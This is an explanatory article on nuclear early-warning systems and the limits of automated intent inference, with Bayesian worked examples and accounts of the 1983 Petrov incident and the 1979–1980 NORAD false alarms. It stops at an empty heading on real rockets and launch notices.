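# Automated Intent Inference in Nuclear Early Warning and Threat Assessment

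## What missile warning sensors report and what they leave open

Missile early warning is the detection of missile launches early enough for political and military leaders to act before the warheads land. The United States, Russia and China all use satellites and ground radars to do this. The sensors measure heat, position and speed, which computers and crews use to work out what an object is, where it came from and roughly where it will come down. No instrument measures why someone launched it, so somebody has to infer the reason, and governments have wondered since the Cold War whether software could do part of that work.

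Intent means what an actor is trying to achieve by an action, or has decided to do next. Intent inference means estimating this from the actor's behaviour and the surrounding circumstances. The U.S. Department of Defense defines capability, by contrast, as roughly the ability to carry out a course of action under given conditions. A missile's range and number of warheads are facts about capability, but whether its owner will fire it next week is a matter of intent, and the owner may not have decided yet.

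Warning can also be tactical or strategic. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is already under way, usually minutes before impact. Strategic warning is notice that an adversary may be preparing to attack, hours to months ahead. Officials do not always distinguish the terms this way. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, complains that US intelligence agencies have used even the word "warning" inconsistently. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes a 2011 rulebook from U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear deterrence, in which strategic warning can arrive minutes, days or longer before hostilities. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, even put the satellites and radars that detect missiles in flight under "strategic warning". Nuclear command, control and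 communications (NC3) comprises the systems through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces.

### One launch, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) lays out the timeline the United States would have to follow for the president to have the option of responding to a Russian long-range missile attack before the missiles land.

| Minutes after launch | Event | Who or what acts |
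|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot plume and sends the data to command centres | Satellite and software |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a missile threat to North America | People |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and dial in advisers | People |
| 9–10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options | People |
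| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, computers update the predicted impact areas, and teams confirm the attack | Radar, software and people |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates | People |
| 17–20 | The president chooses, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order | People |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos | Missile crews |
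| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate | |

The satellites at the top of the table belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). They detect the heat of a rocket engine during the boost phase, the four to seven minutes in which the engine burns. Their predecessors, the Defense Support Program satellites, first flew in 1970. The Space Force sent the last two to a graveyard orbit in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

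When a missile's engine cuts out, its plume disappears and radar takes over the tracking. The missile then coasts along an arc, so a few good measurements of its position and speed are enough to estimate where it will fall. While the engine is burning, the path is still changing and the estimate is rough. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists early-warning radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland. A newer radar at Clear, Alaska, passed its operational trials in December 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Combat Forces Command Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) operational acceptance*.

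Early warning systems deliberately pair infrared sensors with radar to satisfy dual phenomenology, the requirement that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles confirm an attack. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may fool an infrared detector, but it gives a radar nothing to track. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes the rule as a condition for a retaliatory launch. The president can be woken before it is met. On Blair's timetable, the conference call starts and the briefing on retaliation takes place while infrared is the only evidence.

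Commanders use the confirmed data to make the attack assessment, a judgement of whether the warning is valid and of the attack's size, origin and targets. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, makes this assessment for North America. STRATCOM's commander makes it if the responsible commander cannot.

Analysts disagree about how long a president would have to decide. Blair's timetable allows about seven minutes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best, after subtracting the time needed to assess the attack and fire missiles in response. All three estimates are based on a flight time of about half an hour. Missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half that time, before a president following Blair's timetable had finished deliberating.

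The time pressure comes from the option to launch on warning, which means firing missiles in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before the attacking warheads arrive. US officials call their version launch under attack. War on the Rocks dates its adoption to 1979, when planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy both the land-based Minuteman missiles and the command posts. In a paper published by the National Security Archive (2019), Carter administration officials accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes, but thought that as a matter of policy he shouldn't have to. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), the time pressure could lead a president to leave a real attack unanswered or to retaliate against a false one.

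A president can also wait, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines at sea might survive an attack. The Congressional Research Service thinks prompt launch may no longer dominate US plans. But as long as prompt launch remains an option, warning crews have to finish their assessment in time for the president to use it.

### Who, what, when and where

STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, which a later version may have replaced, gives the warning system three jobs. Detection is picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from a background of aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination is identifying which launches threaten US interests, based on their heading and location. Notification is passing the result to command centres, along with the "who, what, when, and where" that a decision needs. The list leaves out "why", which seems sensible because neither detection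 nor discrimination would supply an answer.

"Threat" has a correspondingly narrow meaning. For STRATCOM, a missile threat is any missile event that could endanger North America or the waters within 100 nautical miles of it, Hawaii, US forces, allies or national security interests. A test missile that strays towards Alaska qualifies, as does one fired by mistake, because the classification depends on geography. The exception is launches planned by the United States and Canada, which crews process as "domestic" events. These are distinguished from other launches by a schedule, which sensors cannot detect. The schedule is a small piece of context, meaning evidence from beyond the sensor track, which also includes political tension, exercises, doctrine, the size of a salvo and the known faults of the equipment.

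According to the STRATCOM instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never bring it to zero, and the acceptable rate differs by user. Missiles fired at troops in a region such as the Gulf arrive quickly, so regional commanders accept more false reports to get warnings sooner. Strategic warning, on which a nuclear decision might rest, has to be unambiguous. Hayes calls that demand misleading "if not delusional", since real information is usually degraded.

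In peacetime, an operator in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against slips. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one, which weakens the safeguard when a slip could do the most harm.

### What the software does and what people do

Automation in early warning is about as old as the intercontinental missile. From the late 1950s, a computer network called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment combined data from hundreds of radars used to detect Soviet bombers (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, 2023). Today, software turns satellite data into tracks, combines these into event reports, removes duplicate messages and recalculates impact areas.

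People judge whether a track is real and release the warning. The BBC's *Sparring in space* describes a drill at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado that begins with a shout of "Launch Yemen!" The rest of the crew repeats the call, then follows the missile from its launch site to its likely point of impact. General Thompson, quoted by CBS News, praised the officer on duty when Iran struck Al-Asad air base in Iraq in 2020 for detecting the launch, determining where the missile was and where it was going, working out who was under threat, and sending the messages. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) reports that one crew tracked nearly 200 missiles during Iran's attack of October 2024.

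Most of what the satellites detect is not a missile, and machine learning can help filter it out. Sensor-only classification means deciding what a detected object or event is from physical measurements alone. In January 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was building a program of this kind for SBIRS, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. C4ISRNET's *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) describes how engineers train the software on real data to recognise profiles of speed, shape and altitude. The software checks new tracks against these profiles and flags those that do not look like a real missile, and an operator makes the decision. When a country fields a new weapon, the engineers have to add it to the training data, because a filter not trained on it might classify it as clutter.

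Northrop argued that its filter was needed because more sensitive satellites pick up more things that are not missiles, which makes the false alarm problem worse. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch.

An analyst can use the odds form of Bayes' rule to calculate how far a filter's output, or any other evidence, should move a belief. The odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. On Reim's figures, the prior odds that a track is a real missile are 1 to 1,200. If a filter removes 80% of the false tracks and keeps every real one, the tracks that survive it have a likelihood ratio of five, which brings the odds to 1 to 240. This saves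 the operator a lot of labour but still leaves 240 false tracks to examine for every real one.

Northrop planned to have the filter in operational use in 2025, but it is not clear from the public record whether that happened. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) still qualifies the filter's benefits with "if successful".

The Space Force has been more open about a larger replacement of the ground software, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). A warning squadron at Buckley accepted its data-processing part on 23 September 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE*. The developer, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says the system can detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer. Space Systems Command, which bought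 it, also lists improvements in sensing, including better sensor processing, extended tracking and faster detection.

To train the same kind of software to label a launch "attack" or "not an attack", engineers would need examples of both. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data exist on what a ballistic missile launch looks like, but early-warning systems have failed so rarely that designers would have to simulate the failures. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so every training example of one would be a guess about how it would look.

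### Three questions about intent

Better sensors would help answer some questions about intent but do little for others. One way to tell these questions apart is to consider a perfect sensor, one that detects every launch and every object in flight, measures each without error and never raises a false alarm.

A perfect sensor would eliminate false reports of launches, which are common. A real launch might be an attack, a test or an accident, and the sensor would rule out an attack if the missile was headed for an empty stretch of ocean. But it could not distinguish a deliberate launch from an accidental or unauthorised one if the same type of missile flew the same path. The measurements would be identical, so the likelihood ratio would be one and the odds estimated from context would not change.

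Context can make the prior probability of an attack very low or very high. When Iran fired on the al-Udeid base in Qatar in June 2025, the Buckley crews had advance notice, which the BBC notes is unusual. The missile plumes would have looked the same without it. Defenders of prompt launch also rely on context. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that a president today would be unlikely to read ambiguous warning as an all-out Russian attack. This argument assumes a low prior, which is reasonable in quiet times. In a severe crisis the prior rises, and the same ambiguous data become more alarming.

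Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon is at least looking for software that draws on more than one source. In September 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov drew on such context when he judged a satellite alarm false.

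If the launch is an attack, leaders want to know whether it is limited or total and who the target is. A perfect sensor would help most with these questions. Once the engines stop, it could give an exact count of the missiles and the impact point of each. It would also detect the stealthy submarine-launched cruise missiles that Blair expects today's sensors to miss.

Two gaps would remain. First, if a missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, its track does not show which is on board. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) notes that China and Russia both deploy ground-launched ballistic missiles of this kind. Second, sensors cannot show what the attacker has decided to do next. Twenty missiles in the air at minute fifteen are equally consistent with an attack of twenty and the start of an attack of a thousand. The difference matters a great deal to the response, because a president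 facing a more limited attack might have time to wait.

If an adversary has launched nothing, there is no plume to detect and no track to extend. A perfect sensor could still detect submarines leaving port, bombers dispersing and crews moving warheads out of storage. Analysts call such events indicators, which are observable signs that an adversary is preparing a particular action. But a state does these things when it plans to strike, when it is holding an exercise, and when it fears a strike and wants its forces to survive it. Even exact data on the preparations would therefore not establish their purpose.

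This is the job of strategic warning, and STRATCOM expects such notice to come from intelligence sources, not its satellites. Strategic warning has no thirty-minute deadline, but it also can't be checked the way tactical warning can, by whether the warheads arrive. If a predicted attack doesn't come, the adversary may never have intended to attack, or it may have changed its mind, perhaps because it noticed that the other side was ready.

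## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the United States had attacked. He told them the alarm was false, and he was right. Chatham House, a British research institute, concludes from the incident that people must keep oversight of automated warning systems.

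The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret, and it became public only in the 1990s, when Petrov's former commander, Yury Votintsev, described it. Most of what is known about Petrov's thinking comes from interviews he gave later, some more than thirty years after the event, and his accounts are not always consistent.

### What the satellites reported

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, or "Eye", which had gone on combat duty only the year before. Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that their sensors could detect a burning rocket engine against black space but not against the Earth. The satellites therefore watched the American missile fields from a shallow angle, along the edge of the planet, and a missile came into view once it had climbed five or ten miles. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* gives another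 reason for the angle, which is that sunlight reflected off clouds or snow would cross a long stretch of atmosphere that would absorb much of it before it reached the sensor.

The satellite's viewing angle that night made a false alarm more likely. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the geometry. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was watching Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and when the siren sounded, the base lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. In this alignment, which occurs near the equinox, high clouds can reflect sunlight like a mirror instead of scattering it, and there is little air above them to weaken it. The sensor would have registered a bright infrared spot much like a missile's plume, then others as more clouds reflected the sunlight.

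The cloud explanation is a guess, as Forden and colleagues acknowledge, but a good one. According to Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, Petrov and his colleagues investigated for six months and also traced the alarm to sunlight on clouds. The Sun Journal (2004) instead reported that technicians who assembled computers in Moldova were blamed. The later repairs fit the reflection explanation better. From 1984 the Soviet Union kept a satellite in geostationary orbit, above a fixed point on the equator, to watch the same missile fields from another direction. Programmers also rewrote the software to filter out reflections, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019).

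Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". A minute later it reported a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* reports five more launches after the first, for a total of six. A target had to pass 28 or 29 separate checks before the computer issued such an alert.

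Petrov had little to test the alert against. He checked the readings from other satellites, and both Chatham House and GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) report that these readings seemed to confirm the attack. The reflection does not easily explain this, because the designers had made the satellites' coverage overlap partly so that the sun would not blind all of them at once. Another group of operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles, but his instructions were to go by the computer. Chatham House adds that bad weather prevented any visual check, so if those operators were relying on a visual image, their report was weak evidence that there had been no launch.

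Accounts also differ on what Petrov did next. GBH says he recorded a malfunction instead of notifying the chain of command, while the BBC says he telephoned army headquarters to report one. The alert had probably already gone up the chain without him. Writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), its director Pavel Podvig explains that the computer sent the alarm up automatically once it classified a signal as a launch. Forden and colleagues also think this is possible, because the General Staff seems to have been calling Petrov for more information. If so, his superiors already had the warning, and he was telling them not to believe it.

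### Why Petrov thought it was false

Petrov's best-known reason for judging the alarm false is the number of missiles. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American first strike would be massive, and the screen showed five launches. Forden quotes him as saying, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) calls this his main reason, and Chatham House adds that he would not have expected a first strike to come from a single base. His argument depends on an assumption about what the Americans would be trying to achieve if they attacked; he did not infer their intent from the launches. He worked out what such an attack would look like and saw that the screen showed something else.

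Petrov also distrusted the system. Oko was new and had a poor record. According to Podvig, 11 of its first 31 satellites had self-destructed by 1983 after losing contact with the ground. Petrov was deputy head of the department that maintained Oko's algorithms, according to Russia Matters, and Chatham House reports that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The "highest" reliability rating made him more suspicious, because he doubted that a real signal could have passed every check under those conditions. An officer who knew less about the software might have trusted the same rating. Even so, Petrov told Shuster that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms.

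Ground radar had not confirmed a launch either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), this influenced Petrov because he considered the radars more reliable than the satellites. But a radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that the Soviet radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. For roughly the first half of the flight, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not missiles were coming. According to GBH, Petrov decided after five minutes, when the lack of radar confirmation was almost no evidence against an attack.

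The absence of radar detections would have become informative later. Suppose, hypothetically, that the radars would have detected 95% of real attacks by minute twenty. Detecting nothing by then would be twenty times more probable if the alarm was false, so an officer who had started at even odds could lower his estimate of the probability of an attack to about 5%. Petrov told the BBC that he was sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had exploded.

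In some interviews Petrov gave different reasons. He told GBH in 2016 that he had acted more on gut feeling than on logic, that he refused to cause a third world war, and that the people on the other side probably did not want one. He had said something similar to Shuster the year before. But in an Associated Press interview that the Los Angeles Times carried in 2015, he said he had no time to think about starting a world war and had to decide how far to trust the computer. The difference matters because a person who refuses to start a war might report a false alarm even while thinking that an attack is quite likely.

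### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much of the conclusion rests on the five missiles. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that in a given hour of a crisis, an attack and a false alarm each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that an attack triggers the alarm 99% of the time. That is a very high risk of attack, since a year of such hours would make one more likely than not. A million such hours would include about 100 attacks, 99 of which would trigger the alarm, and about 100 false alarms. An officer who hears the alarm and knows nothing else therefore faces roughly even odds that the attack is real.

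Now the officer sees only five missiles. If American doctrine calls for a mass attack, perhaps 1% of attacks would show so few, compared with 90% of false alarms. About one of the 99 real alarms would then show five missiles, as would 90 of the 100 false ones. The probability of an attack falls to about 1 in 91, or roughly 1%.

This result depends mostly on the estimate that only 1% of attacks would be so small, which is a belief about how the United States would fight rather than sensor data. If American doctrine made small strikes common, so that half of all attacks would show five missiles, about 50 real alarms would match what the screen showed, against the same 90 false ones. The probability of an attack would then be about 35%.

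The prior probability of an attack is lower in peacetime. The table also includes a quiet hour, in which an attack is 100 times less likely but false alarms are just as common.

| What the officer knows | Probability of attack, crisis hour | Probability of attack, quiet hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| The alarm has sounded | About 50% | About 1% |
| Five missiles, and 1% of attacks are that small | About 1% | About 0.01% |
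| Five missiles, and 50% of attacks are that small | About 35% | About 0.5% |

In a quiet period, the officer could dismiss the alarm under either doctrine, but in a crisis the decision would depend on the doctrine. September 1983 was closer to a crisis. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and NATO was preparing an exercise that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for an invasion. Petrov had to reason that the alarm was false even though the political context made it more believable.

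Petrov said in several interviews that he had put the odds at 50-50. In the example, that is the probability before anyone counts the missiles. If he still thought the odds were even when he made his report, he gave the five-missile argument much less weight than most retellings do. But he may only have meant that he wasn't sure.

The example leaves out real launches that are accidental or unauthorised. Suppose that such a launch is 100 times less likely than a deliberate attack in the crisis hour, but would involve about five missiles 90% of the time. Once five missiles appear on the screen, an accidental or unauthorised launch is about as likely as a deliberate attack. The argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles applies only to deliberate attacks.

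### How far the lesson goes

Anyone who reasoned the same way would dismiss a real attack if it was small. Soviet leaders at the time feared a decapitating strike, meant to destroy the leadership before it could respond. This fear motivated Project RYaN, their attempt to compute American intent. Business Insider's *Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer 'saved' the world from nuclear war* (2018) points out that five missiles could have levelled Moscow. The article calls such an attack nonsensical because hundreds of Soviet missile sites would have survived to retaliate. That seems right for the United States in 1983, but it is less clear for a country that plans limited nuclear strikes or has learned that its adversary treats small salvos as computer faults.

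The same argument can also make a false alarm look like an attack. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent missiles. To extend the invented example, suppose that 90% of attacks but only 1% of false alarms show hundreds of missiles. An officer in the crisis hour who reasoned as Petrov did would then conclude that an attack was about 99% likely.

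One correct call is also weak evidence of how reliable people are. An officer who is right 99% of the time would have been only about twice as likely to make that call as one who tossed a coin. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would also have been right that night. Podvig notes that false alarms happened all the time, so such an officer would have built up a good record but would have missed a real attack.

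Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that the others, as professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. This would have been a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Nobody can test his claim, but if he was right, the human safeguard depended on who happened to be working. Chatham House reports that he was on duty only because a colleague was ill.

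Sources disagree about how much depended on Petrov. The BBC describes a retaliatory strike as almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Podvig, in his article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, argues that Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre, ending with the General Staff. If all of them had believed the alarm, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which readied the missile forces to retaliate without launching anything. Soviet planners were working towards an option that translators call "launch under attack", the same name as an American option. The American version allows a launch before any warheads land, but in Podvig's account the Soviet version meant firing the surviving missiles after the first warheads had landed.

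The system's design supports him. The Soviet military built it to detect an attack large enough to threaten its ability to retaliate, and never required it to detect isolated launches. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003) adds that early-warning work began in the 1960s to support Moscow's missile defences, when the Soviet Union had no missiles suited to launching on warning. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, also told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited, but for radar confirmation, which would have come well before any explosion.

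Podvig's argument is probably the stronger one, because he describes how the Soviet command system worked, while the popular version tends to assume that it worked like the American one. But frightened leaders might not have followed procedure after a confirmed warning, and Forden and colleagues found it unclear who could have authorised a launch at the time. Podvig himself writes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

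### What software would have needed

According to Podvig, Oko's designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment. For software to reach Petrov's conclusion the way he did, the designers would first have had to program it to account for the possibility of error. A high reliability rating probably meant that the signal closely matched a missile's. The probability that there was a missile also depended on how often something else produced the same match. The software would have needed an estimate of its own false alarm rate, and after a year of service there was little experience from which to make one.

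The software would also have had to treat the five reports as related rather than independent. Five separate sensors reporting one launch each would be strong evidence, but these reports all came from one satellite looking almost directly into the sun, which might have been repeating the same error. The rating should therefore not have risen with each new report. The software would also have needed a timetable of when missiles should appear on radar, so that it could ignore the absence of detections before then and give it weight afterwards.

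The five-missile argument would have been easy to add to a warning algorithm. Chatham House agrees that programmers could include the number of missiles, but doubts that they could foresee every situation in which the algorithm would be used. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that rule-based systems often do badly in new situations because they can only follow the rules they have. A rule that small salvos are probably false alarms would have worked in September 1983, but if American doctrine had changed, it would have kept giving the same answer until someone noticed and rewrote it.

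The prior would have been harder to supply. Someone would have had to enter an estimate of how likely an American attack was that night, and the obvious source was the Soviet government, which was unusually afraid of one. If that estimate had been high enough, the probability of an attack would have remained uncomfortably high even after applying the five-missile rule.

Software could have reached the right answer without inferring what the Americans wanted. The positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile base were all predictable, so a program could have calculated in advance when they would line up and marked any launch reported from Malmstrom at that moment as doubtful. Soviet engineers did something close to this afterwards, when they added a filter for reflections and a satellite that gave a second view. Both changes improved sensor-only classification.

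## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Petrov had to judge the 1983 alarm largely on his own. An American officer with a similar warning would have joined a telephone conference in which several command posts compared their data and followed written rules. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate ambiguous signals. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help US forces survive an attack. The third level, the missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980. According to a 1977 White House table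 published by the National Security Archive, officers moved up to this level immediately if NORAD's confidence in the threat was medium or high.

In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America, all at the lowest level. They held only four threat assessment conferences, two caused by real objects and two by errors inside NORAD's computer system.

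### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers appeared on the live warning displays. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the data looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Petrov's argument would have failed here. Whoever wrote the scenario presumably based it on how the Soviet Union was expected to fight, so an officer who compared the display with Soviet doctrine would have found a good match.

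NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and the Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference. Staff discovered the error because some sensors sent their data directly to the command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, report that officials at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. NORAD's staff noticed inconsistencies after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars had detected none and the satellites had reported no launches, though both were working normally. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

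The lack of satellite detections was much stronger evidence against an attack than the lack of Soviet radar detections early in the 1983 alarm, because satellites should detect hundreds of missile plumes shortly after launch. Suppose working satellites would miss an attack of that size one time in a thousand. An officer who began at even odds could then lower the probability of an attack to about 0.1% without considering Soviet intentions.

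Some forces had already reacted. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event, but he was also defending the system. The National Security Archive has also highlighted an account that contradicts Brown's, in which NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way.

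Carter wrote on Brown's memo that he should have been told immediately. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, called it an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said it was impossible to work out what had happened, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

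The alarm also left US officials unsure of Soviet motives. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger". William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, thought the message was the start of a propaganda campaign. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, he cites the message's tone and its similarity to what the Soviet news agency was publishing. But a frightened government might also have complained in public, so the similarity was weak evidence of what Brezhnev wanted.

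### June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. In May 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

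On 28 May the SAC display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody raised the alert. A longer episode began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) and *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from the National Security Archive.

| Minutes after first false display | What the displays showed | What people did |
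|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, soon 200 | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2–6 | SAC: display cleared | SAC told crews to shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 14 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles, all of which had already landed | The Pentagon convened a missile display conference |
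| 24 | | The Pentagon moved up to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | | Pacific Command launched its airborne command post |
| 32–33 | | The conference ended, then SAC's alert |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, for three reasons. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change in any way an attack would explain, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The sensor check was the strongest evidence, while comparing the displays required no knowledge of missiles. Judging that the numbers made no sense was closer to Petrov's reasoning, although it took little knowledge of Soviet doctrine to doubt that 220 missiles had already landed.

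None of the three reasons concerned the political situation, even though relations were poor after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Planners had already built a political judgement into the procedures by assuming that a surprise attack was possible at any time and that bombers would have only minutes to escape. SAC therefore started engines on any indication of an attack, even when officers knew that the data was ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent because sending crews to their aircraft did not commit anyone to an attack. But under the rule, the response was the same whether or not there was a crisis, and regardless of what the duty officer believed.

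The conferences could also trigger measures that none of the participants thought necessary. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Pacific Command launched its aircraft because the conference had been called, and the plane stayed up for several hours. Soviet officers watching American forces might have interpreted such measures as signs of an attack. When journalists asked whether this could start a chain reaction, a US defence official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

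NORAD then put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and a program installed to catch the error missed it. SAC started its engines again. Within four minutes, NORAD reported that there was no threat, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a threat assessment conference that day. This is probably a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the incident, places it below that level.

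Afterwards the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to raise their alert level on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. NORAD's talking paper has a looser rule for SAC, which could also act if NORAD reported medium or high confidence. Engineers removed the missile counts from the line-check message. The command posts kept a telephone line open so people could override false computer warnings, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser.

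Direct data exposes errors in the computers between the sensor and the screen. It would not have caught a false alarm like Petrov's, in which the sensor itself produced the false signal, so the crews still needed dual phenomenology.

More checking can also delay the response to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have coped if an enemy had fed false data into the system before attacking. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis.

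Brzezinski may have come close to recommending retaliation. In an account by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, and so does the figure of 2,200, because the faulty chip was inserting 2s, but the figure of 250 does not. On either date, the command posts had doubts within minutes, so if the calls happened as Gates describes, Brzezinski heard about the alarm well before he heard about the doubts.

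### Real rockets and launch notices

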